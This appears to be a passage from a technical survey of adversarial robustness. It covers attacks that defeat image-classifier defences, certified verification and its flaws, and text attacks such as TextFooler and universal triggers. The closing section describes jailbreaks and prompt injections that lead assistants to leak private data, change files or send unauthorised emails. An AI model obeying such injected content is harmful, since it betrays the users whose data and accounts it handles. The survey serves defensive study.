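Here *x̂* is the image under attack. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough for the attack to work over many steps. The team named the technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) and used it to cut PixelDefend's accuracy from 46% to 9%.

Other defences change the image or the network at random, so a gradient computed from a single random version misleads the attacker. Xie and others resized and padded each image at random, and dismissed an attack covering many combinations of size and padding as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random versions and reduced the defended network's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

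Thermometer encoding, proposed by Buckman and others, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to keep 80% accuracy under attack. A transfer attack from another model had already lowered accuracy to 67%, a sign that something was wrong, since an attacker with less information should not do better. BPDA lowered it to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50% in the same comparison, so the encoding had made the network easier to attack, because the attack used in training could not find the inputs that would fool the network.

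Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of this problem:

- one-step attacks beat many-step attacks
- black-box attacks beat white-box attacks
- an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images
- random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss
- a larger budget does not help the attacker

Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was genuinely robust. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that it is not proof, because the list does not cover every way a gradient can be misleading. Athalye and colleagues, who compiled the list, had already made the same point.

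Later purification defences used diffusion models, the type of generative model behind many picture generators. Talluri describes 2025 work by Kassis and others, who found that the robustness of these defences collapsed once the attacker computed the gradient correctly and drew enough random samples. Purifying an image several times and taking the most common label did not prevent this. The defences failed in much the same way as in 2018, despite using a better generative model.

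### Adaptive attacks

By 2020 nearly every paper proposing a defence included an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether these tests were good enough by attacking thirteen defences from leading conferences. They substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen using existing techniques. The defences' designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

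One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All by Xiao and others, shows how a defence can look strong but provide no protection. Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers. An ordinary network typically passes on all the positive ones. This defence passes on only the *k* largest, here the top tenth, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which numbers are kept, and the network's output jumps. Plotted against the image, the loss looks like a jumble of small plateaus, each far narrower than the perturbation budget. As Xiao and others intended, the gradient describes only the plateau containing the current image and gives an attacker no information about the loss beyond it.

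They tested the defence with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with transfer attacks from a separately trained copy, and reported 50.0% accuracy at 8/255 when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, but the loss fluctuated and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 random perturbations about as large as the budget, which smoothed out the plateaus and showed the overall direction of the slope. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy was 0.16%. A model with adversarial training alone would have classified nearly half the images correctly, so adding this defence, too, had removed almost all the robustness that the training provided.

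The noise-based detector failed for another reason. It caught images on which the classifier was unusually confident, which PGD produces, and images unusually close to a boundary, which the Carlini–Wagner attack produces. Tramèr and colleagues avoided both oddities by picking an ordinary image from another class and altering their own image until the classifier's raw scores for the two matched. The detector flagged at most 17% of the results. When they also averaged over the noise, it flagged none, even though it wrongly flagged some ordinary images.

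Attacks in the two studies defeated or weakened 20 of the 22 defences tested. The other two were both forms of adversarial training. Neither team chose its defences at random, but Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen before they knew the results. Given these results, the robustness figure that developers report for a new defence deserves little weight in an assurance case until outsiders have attacked the defence.

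### Where robustness stands

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended models with AutoAttack, a package of four attacks, and also lists any lower accuracy that a stronger attack has produced. It lists an accuracy under attack of 44.04% for the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group trained. The group reported 45.8% in 2017, so stronger attacks since then have lowered the figure by less than two percentage points.

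Progress since then has been steady but slow. The best accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255 rose from about 66% in late 2020 to 71.07% in 2023. An ordinary network in the same test classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly, but 0.0% under attack.

Which CIFAR-10 model ranks as most robust depends on the attacks used. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) puts MeanSparse first, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack. MeanSparse takes a network that has already had adversarial training and suppresses small variations in its internal features. In April 2026, however, RobustBench also listed an attack using BPDA that reduced MeanSparse's accuracy to 73.10%. That put it second, behind a network by Bartoldson and colleagues with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

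MeanSparse was built on that same network, so adding it seems not to have improved robustness. The same thing happened with two other models. One appeared to rise from 71.07% to 72.08% with MeanSparse, but scored only 68.94% under the BPDA attack. RobustBench shows the other, tested on CIFAR-100, appearing to rise from 42.67% to 44.78% and then falling to 42.25%. A gain of one or two points over the previous record is therefore weak evidence of progress, even when a standard attack package has confirmed it.

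The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Since then, researchers have mostly added small components to adversarially trained networks. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, raised a small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.28% to 47.28%. Under 20 steps of PGD, the same component appeared to add 9.5 points, so testing with PGD alone would have made the gain look about three times as large. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, proposes another component and acknowledges that it makes the network's output change abruptly, which defeats standard gradient attacks. Wang therefore had to design a special attack to test it, and outside evaluators will need to do the same.

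### The accuracy cost

Papers on defences usually report the clean accuracy of the defended model but not that of the same network with ordinary training. Bunzel looked up the missing figure for 186 models on RobustBench.

| Test | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean clean gap to the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.92 points (41 models) |
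| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −4.04 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −13.96 points (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 points (30 models) |

The last column covers only models whose exact architecture has a published score. Bunzel also gives gaps that use a related architecture where there is no exact match. Including these makes little difference to the first row (−7.59 points), but gives −17.47 points for CIFAR-100, which looks too large. The gap listed for the top CIFAR-100 model implies that its ordinary counterpart scores 95.34%, which is the counterpart's score on the much easier CIFAR-10.

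These averages include many old models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% on clean images, about two points below the 95 to 96% that Bunzel gives for ordinary networks of similar design.

If an ordinary network gets everything wrong under attack and all errors do equal harm, adversarial training is worthwhile on the ImageNet averages once about 15% of inputs are attacks, because 8.52 / (8.52 + 46.69) = 0.15. For the record CIFAR-10 model, the threshold is 2 to 3%. Few systems face attacks on 15% of their inputs, so for an ImageNet-like task adversarial training is usually justified only if a successful attack would do more harm than an ordinary error.

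Researchers disagree about whether defending a model must reduce its accuracy on unaltered images. Tsipras and others argued in 2019 that for some problems it must. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one feature of an image gives the right class 90% of the time and is too large for an attacker to alter. Another 10,000 features each lean towards the right class by 0.03, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Added together, these faint features are right 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who can shift each of them by 0.06 reverses the lean and makes them wrong 99.9% of the time. To withstand this attack, a developer has to rely on the first feature and accept 90% accuracy on unaltered images instead of 99.9%. The example fits the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that networks rely on faint but useful patterns.

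Pang and others, however, argued in 2022 that robustness and accuracy could be reconciled with a better definition of robust error. People recognise both clean images and most attacked ones, which is some evidence that robustness doesn't require a large loss of clean accuracy. The loss has also shrunk, with the mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rising from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, reaches 95.19% accuracy on clean images and 69.71% under attack.

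The theoretical argument is sound for problems like the made-up one, but it doesn't show how closely classifying photographs resembles them. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that much of the early loss of accuracy came from poor training methods and too little data. The larger gap on CIFAR-100 may mean that faint patterns matter more when there are many similar classes to tell apart, though developers have also put less work into that test.

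### What more computing can buy

Bartoldson and colleagues set their record in the course of a study of scale. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, covering 233 combinations of model and dataset, and fitted formulas to the results. With perfect synthetic data, one of these reduces to

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but *E* remains however much the developer spends.

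The formulas showed that earlier teams had used networks that were too large and trained them on too few images. A network with 79 million parameters beat the previous record-holder, which had 267 million, with the same training compute. The formulas also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record network. That many operations would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time.

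To find out where the limit came from, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Assuming people would also correctly classify the images the network got right, the team estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%. They judged 727 of these 2,629 images invalid because the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition or made it look like something else. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate rises to 96.46%.

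A budget of 8/255 can therefore change the right answer for such small pictures, so a perfect score is not a sensible target. The human figure is rough because it comes from three people on the research team, and the attack targeted the network rather than them. The forecast also holds only for 2024 methods. Nothing has contradicted it so far. The record on RobustBench had not moved by April 2026, and the later gains have come from changes to the network rather than from scale.

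### Changes outside the budget

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets an attacker move all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by that amount. The resulting change is about 1.74 in the ℓ2 norm, more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5 that RobustBench uses. But that ℓ2 limit lets an attacker move a single value by 0.5 if the others stay the same, which is about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. Each limit allows changes that the other forbids, so a network trained only on faint changes spread over the whole image may fail on a strong change in one spot.

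Talluri describes a benchmark by Dai and others (2023) that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average across attacks had improved. This is less alarming if the strongest attacks changed the images a lot. But an attacker can choose the kind of change that works best, so an assurance case should use the worst result among the changes that an attacker of that system could make, rather than the average across attacks.

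### Robust models and human vision

There is some evidence that robust networks, which ignore tiny changes to an image, respond to images more as people do. When researchers alter images to change how a robust network responds, the changes tend to affect people too. In earlier work with simple images built to make a robust and an ordinary network disagree, people mostly agreed with the robust one.

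In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report a harder test of the assumption that robust networks classify images as people do. They used four ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained at a perturbation size of 4/255. For each pair, they searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that the two networks confidently assigned to different classes, such as lion and race car. The search used no gradients, so obfuscated gradients could not have distorted it. Sixty people then each chose between the two labels for a share of the 1,008 resulting pictures, and ten people judged each picture.

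Each network's label matched a person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The majority choice of the other people who saw the same picture matched that person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on pictures that all ten people classified the same way.

The near-chance result is less bad than it sounds, because every choice agreed with exactly one of the two networks, so the four scores had to average about 50%. One network could still have stood out. A network that matched human perception would have scored about 86% and pushed the others below 50%, but none did. Seventeen other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer measure of the general gap between models and people. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

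These results are consistent with the networks' robustness scores. In adversarial training, a network learns to keep its label unchanged within a small distance of each training photograph. The training does not directly specify where one class should end and another begin in the large space between photographs, where the generated pictures lie. Among the 17 models, Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between robust accuracy and agreement with people. A developer who needs a classifier to classify unfamiliar objects the way people do therefore has to test for that separately.

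## Mathematical proofs that a model resists attack

The robustness figures for defended models so far all depend on the attacks tried, and a better attack can lower them. A certificate avoids this weakness because it is a proof that, for one input and a stated budget, no allowed change alters the model's output. A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the verifier has found a certificate.

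Attacks give an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a CIFAR-10 network that classifies 83.54% of clean images correctly. At a budget of 2/255, a verifier proved the network both correct and robust on 66.04% of the images, and ran out of time on another 6.58%. If the proofs are correct, the true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%, and no attack within the budget can reduce the network's accuracy on these images below 66.04%.

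A certificate shows only that the model's answer will not change, so the answer may still be wrong. Each certificate also covers a single image, so certifying a whole test set guarantees nothing about images outside it. A system could certify each new input as it arrives, but only if the method is fast enough.

### Bounding the output

Most verifiers work out the range of outputs that a network could produce. A common type of unit, the ReLU, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs the sum if this is positive, and zero otherwise.

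Suppose a unit has weights 2 and −1 and receives the inputs 0.5 and 0.2. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, the first input can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. The smallest possible weighted sum is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the largest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Both are positive, so the output lies between 0.5 and 1.1 whatever the attacker does.

The verifier does this for every unit in a layer, then uses the resulting ranges as inputs to the next layer. If the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the proof is complete.

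These ranges always contain the true values, but they are often much too wide. Suppose two units both pass on the same input, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a later unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives −0.2 to 0.2 because it doesn't track that the two numbers are equal. Over many layers, the excess grows until the ranges are too wide to prove anything. CROWN and related verifiers therefore bound each unit with linear formulas in the original inputs, which lets terms like these cancel.

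A linear formula still can't match a ReLU unit exactly if the unit's sum could be either negative or positive, because the output bends at zero. The verifier has to enclose the bent line between two straight ones, and the gap between them widens the final range. α-CROWN, a later version, adjusts the slopes of these lines to make the final range as tight as it can. If the range is still too wide, the verifier hasn't proved that the model resists attack, but it hasn't found a successful attack either.

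### Branch and bound

A verifier can remove the bend by splitting the problem into two cases. In one, the unit's sum is positive and the unit passes it on unchanged. In the other, the sum is negative and the unit outputs zero. The response is a straight line in each case, so the bounds are tighter. If a case remains undecided, the verifier splits it again on another unit. This procedure, called branch and bound, ends when the bounds have settled every case or when one case yields an adversarial example. A verifier is called complete if it is guaranteed to reach one of these results given enough time.

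Verifiers that split undecided units into cases can take a very long time. Fifty undecided units can produce 2⁵⁰ cases, which is more than a thousand trillion. Good bounds usually eliminate most of them early, but no known method does so for every network. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of test problems that encode 3-SAT logic puzzles as ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore solve all 3-SAT puzzles quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

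The number of cases can also grow very large because of what the attacker is allowed to change. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, consider an attacker who may change any five pixels by any amount. An image of 28 by 28 pixels contains about 2.4 trillion sets of five. Verifiers for this problem try to prove many sets safe at once. For example, a proof that covers all changes to a group of ten pixels covers the 252 sets of five within it. The verifiers split a group only when the bounds fail to prove it safe. On fully connected networks for small images, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidate cases, in an average of 75 seconds each, compared with 42.5% for the best earlier verifier.

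### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP, held every year since 2020, is the best public record of what verifiers can do. The organisers run all the tools themselves on rented machines of equal cost. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, up from the seven listed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for a timeout, an error or an "unknown". It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its expected score only if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right. The organisers then rescale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

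The main track had 3,373 problems from 24 benchmarks. The networks in these benchmarks classify images, sentences and malware, detect objects, predict power flows and steer aircraft. α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound to the linear formulas, won with 2,344.0 points out of 2,400 and solved 94% of the problems. It had won every year from 2021 to 2025. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

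The winner's results on image classifiers were more mixed:

| Networks | Problems | Proved robust | Attack found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 for ImageNet, 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 11.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 20% |
| Traffic signs, 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 20% |
| Networks trained to be easy to certify | 60 | 27 | 11 | 36.7% |
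| Vision transformers, under 0.1 million | 200 | 123 | 0 | 38.5% |

Some of the 18 VGG16 problems let the attacker change only one pixel, so that result is less impressive than it looks. But several benchmarks exclude images that a simple method could certify, which makes their unsolved shares higher than they would be on ordinary images. The certified-training benchmark's designer also ran α,β-CROWN on every test image for its six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of 60,000 attempts, 2,994 (5%) timed out, and the worst network had a timeout rate of 14.33%.

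At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the better of those networks has a certified accuracy of 35.49% and a clean accuracy of 57.19%. The most robust adversarially trained network on RobustBench is 73.71% accurate under attack and 93.68% accurate on clean images, though it is probably much larger and trained on far more data. Developers who want proofs at this perturbation size currently have to accept a much less accurate classifier.

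Verification works better for small control networks. The ACAS Xu benchmark uses 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft. Three tools solved all of its 186 problems. Three tools also solved all 12 problems in another benchmark, which involved checking safety properties for every state a controller could be in, within stated limits. Proofs like these can cover a system's whole operating range, which is far more useful than covering a small region around one photograph.

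### Lipschitz bounds

Developers who need certificates for larger networks can use methods that skip the case analysis. One method bounds how fast the network's output can change. Suppose the correct class scores 3 higher than the next class, and that lead can shrink by at most 2 for each unit of change in the input. Then no change smaller than 1.5 can alter the answer. The limit of 2 is a Lipschitz constant, and checking an image against it takes milliseconds.

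The simplest way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the constants of all its layers, but the result can be far too large. For 20 layers that can each double the size of a change, the product is about a million, even if no change would be doubled by every layer. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this by building a network from operations that never enlarge a change, mainly rotations and shifts. They trained networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at an ℓ2 radius of 1.

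### Randomized smoothing

Lipschitz networks need a special design. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that works with any classifier, sharpening weaker results by others. The developer adds random noise to the image many times, runs the classifier *f* on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. This procedure is itself a classifier, called the smoothed classifier *g*:

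$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\xi)=c\big),\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here ξ is the noise, drawn independently for each pixel value from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose that *f* gives class *A* with probability at least *p<sub>A</sub>*, and any other class with probability at most *p<sub>B</sub>*, where *p<sub>B</sub>* is no larger than *p<sub>A</sub>*. Then *g* returns *A* for every change with an ℓ2 size below

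$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Practitioners usually set *p<sub>B</sub>* to 1 − *p<sub>A</sub>*, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(*p<sub>A</sub>*). If σ is 0.5 and *p<sub>A</sub>* is at least 0.99, the radius is at least about 1.16, because Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. When an attacker changes the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ too. Consider every classifier that gives *A* for 99% of the copies around the original image, and look for the one that does worst after the move. It should put its 1% of wrong answers where the move will bring the most new copies, which is far out in the direction of δ. The worst case is therefore a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with *A* on the near side. The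 probability of *A* after the move is then

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

In the example, the boundary is 1.16 from the original image. A change of 0.5 reduces the probability of *A* from 99% to about 91%, and a change of 1.16 reduces it to exactly 50%. Every other classifier with the same 99% gives *A* at least these probabilities after changes of the same size, so *A* keeps its majority for any change smaller than 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone, since the real classifier might be the worst case.

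Nobody can compute *p<sub>A</sub>* exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class, then another 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on *p<sub>A</sub>* with 99.9% confidence. If this bound is not above one half, the method gives no certificate. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, or about ten in 10,000. Sampling also limits the certified radius, which is only about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

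Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds in 2019. Predicting without a certificate needs only 100 copies of the image and took 0.15 seconds, but the system can abstain when the vote is close. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may be able to force a close vote. The system would then give a wrong answer only with the small probability allowed for, but it may often give no answer, which could be just as bad in a moving vehicle.

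The ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, on 500 images, are now mainly of historical interest. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) compares several newer versions, and the last column gives their highest figure.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy, Cohen and colleagues | Highest in Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.4% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 52.4% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 25.2% |

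Much of the gain comes from a 2023 method by Carlini and others, which uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. The choice of σ is still a compromise, because raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 increases the share of images certified at radius 2.0 from 0% to 24.0% but lowers the share at radius 1.0 from 52.4% to 37.4%.

Sun and colleagues try to avoid the compromise by choosing σ separately for each image. They prove that the guarantee holds if σ is constant throughout the certified region, and use a second smoothed model to certify that it is. Their method reached 60.6% at radius 0.5, against 55.8% for the best earlier method of this kind. But plain smoothing with σ = 0.5 did better than both at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

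### Errors in the proofs

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported an attack without a valid example. One new tool accounted for 955 of the 1,135 such cases because of a late bug in how it wrote out its examples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. The winner had one, on a benchmark in which the designers had hidden adversarial examples that ordinary attacks miss.

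The competition's organisers can catch a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample or the answer is known in advance. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 images and got full marks, while the competition's overall winner proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed images on which they could find an attack, so there was little chance of exposing a false proof. ACT proved only 35 CIFAR-100 problems to the winner's 127, so its perfect score on the transformers is somewhat suspicious. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require proofs that a separate program can check.

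Even a correct proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one in use, because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic and computers round numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested a certifier whose code others had formally verified, and found images that it certified even though a change within the certified distance altered the network's answer. For three ordinary networks, this happened only at distances of about two millionths or less. A search at the usual distances found no errors.

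The result was worse when Murray assumed that an attacker had set the network's weights. The attack adds a huge number inside the network and then subtracts it. The two cancel in exact arithmetic, but a computer that keeps about seven digits rounds away most of the detail before the subtraction. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. Murray found false certificates for 24 of these, and for 7.9% of the certified images with a CIFAR-10 network. A company that certifies a model from a supplier it doesn't fully trust therefore needs a method that accounts for rounding. Murray provides one for simple networks. It rejected every certificate known to be false, still took only milliseconds per image, and reduced certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10.

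Certified accuracy can also depend heavily on the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in their seed. Their clean accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but at one budget their certified accuracies averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For ten classifiers of frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation of certified accuracy reached 11.8 points.

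Le and Cao compare this spread with the improvements of 2 to 10 points that eleven papers, including LipNeXt, reported without confidence intervals. The comparison is a little unfair because their networks were small and not trained for robustness, and the spread was largest at a budget where about half the proofs failed, so that small differences between networks mattered most. Networks trained to be certifiable may well vary less. The variation doesn't invalidate a certificate for a particular network, but a developer who retrains the network has to certify it again and may get a very different result.

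### Certificates for text

Norms suit images because a slightly brighter pixel rarely changes what a picture shows. Text has no equivalent, since changing one letter can turn "now" into "not" and reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase may change every word and keep the meaning. Researchers have therefore had to define other limits on what an attacker may change. Work from 2019 onwards certified text classifiers against listed word substitutions. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five permitted versions, there are about 95 trillion possible sentences. Interval bounds can cover them all at once, but a real attacker can make changes that aren't on the list.

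The safeNLP benchmark in the 2026 competition uses medical queries and questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. Each sentence has variants with typing errors, changed words or paraphrasing, and a language model converts every variant into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier must prove that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains all the variants. The two best tools solved all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662.

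A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers every sentence that falls inside the box, but an attacker's paraphrase may fall outside it. The proof also covers only the final classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the much larger language model that supplies its input.

A certificate for a chatbot would be much harder to obtain. Hu and colleagues note that attention, the central operation in modern language models, has no straightforward Lipschitz bound. It is also unclear what the certificate should prove. The relevant property is closer to "no prompt produces forbidden content" than to "the output stays the same", because a chatbot should be free to word its answer differently when the question changes. That property does not limit the attacker to small changes, and it needs a precise definition of forbidden content. Some developers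 instead build limits into the system around the model, so that certain actions are impossible whatever the model outputs.

### Certified radii and real attacks

For images, the main weakness is that the certified changes are small. Within an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one pixel value across its full range, or 100 values by 25 of their 255 steps each. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, the change is less than one step per value. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 permits changes with an ℓ2 size of up to 6.1, about twice the largest radius that Cohen and colleagues reported, so their certificates don't cover the standard laboratory attack.

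An ℓ2 certificate does not necessarily cover ℓ∞ attacks of the same numerical size, which is easy to overlook when the numbers look alike. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares the two at matching sizes. Accuracy under attack was higher than certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 points. The paper rightly treats this as a consistency check, not as proof that the certificates cover the attacks.

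Physical attacks are even further outside the certified range. Suppose a sticker covers 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the picture, and changes every colour value there by half its range. The ℓ2 size of that change is about 43. A certificate at a radius of 1, 2 or 3 does not cover it, even though a person would easily recognise the object.

Researchers can certify a model directly against physical changes if they can describe those changes mathematically. One benchmark in the 2026 competition covers small movements of a camera in a room, and the winner solved 99 of its 100 problems, 93 of them with a proof. The movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, far smaller than the shaking of a camera on a moving robot.

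## Laboratory attacks on language models

Text consists of separate symbols, so an attacker must swap, add or delete whole characters or words and can't simply follow a gradient as PGD does. Norms don't suit text, so each attack also needs its own rule for what the attacker may change, and some of the highest success rates came from attacks with loose rules.

### Attacks on older text models

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, avoided the problem by adding a sentence to the text and leaving the original unchanged. They used SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are phrases from Wikipedia paragraphs. Their program changes key words in a question, for example replacing ABC's domestic distribution with NBC's foreign distribution. It then invents an answer of the same type as the correct one and combines it with the altered question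 to form a statement. Five paid workers each correct the statement's grammar, and three others remove any version that contradicts the correct answer. The attack tries each remaining version at the end of the paragraph and keeps the one that produces the model's worst answer.

Across 16 published systems, the attack reduced the average F1 score, which measures how far an answer overlaps with the right one, from 75.4% to 36.4%. People's scores also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, largely because the attack keeps the lowest score from up to five versions and people occasionally make mistakes. When one sentence was picked at random instead, people scored 89.2% and the systems averaged about 47%. The systems accepted a sentence about something else because it shared words with the question. This is the opposite of the fault in image classifiers, which react to changes that don't matter.

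*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that replaces words in a text until a classifier changes its label. TextFooler first deletes each word in turn to measure how much the classifier's score depends on it. It then works through the words, starting with the most important. For each one, it tries up to 50 near-synonyms and discards those that fail automatic checks on grammar and meaning. BERT, a leading language model at the time, correctly labelled 90.9% of IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. After TextFooler changed an average of 6.1% of the words, BERT's accuracy fell to 13.6%.

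Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning. The average answer was 3.28 on a scale where 4 meant "agree" and 5 "strongly agree". In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling", so a classifier that switched from positive to negative was arguably right. When the team tightened the limits to match people's judgements and added a grammar checker, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reports that four widely used ways of choosing replacement words often produce invalid ones. Much of BERT's apparent weakness therefore came from loose limits on the attack, though some of it was real.

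Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used gradients to search for short sequences of words that cause the same error on any input. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When it did, adding a single word cut accuracy from about 90% to below 1%, even on a model not used in the search. Wallace and colleagues also noted that an attacker could edit a web page so that a home assistant reading it would give an answer the attacker had chosen.

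Some serious failures were found without searching for adversarial inputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a set of tests modelled on software testing. Some tests are simple cases with known answers. Others change an input in a way that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another, or in a way that should shift the answer in a known direction. The team tested commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that classify text as positive or negative. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the services failed between 90.4% and 100% of the time. Customers often write sentences like this, so these failure rates are more relevant to ordinary use than the success rate of an optimised attack.

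### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Someone attacking a chatbot can write anything at all, so the number of attempts replaces the perturbation budget as the main limit.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that jailbreaks and prompt injections usually do different kinds of harm. Jailbreaks mostly produce harmful content, while injections harm a particular user, for example by getting an assistant to leak private data, change files or send unauthorised emails. The harm from an injection therefore depends heavily on what the assistant has permission to do.

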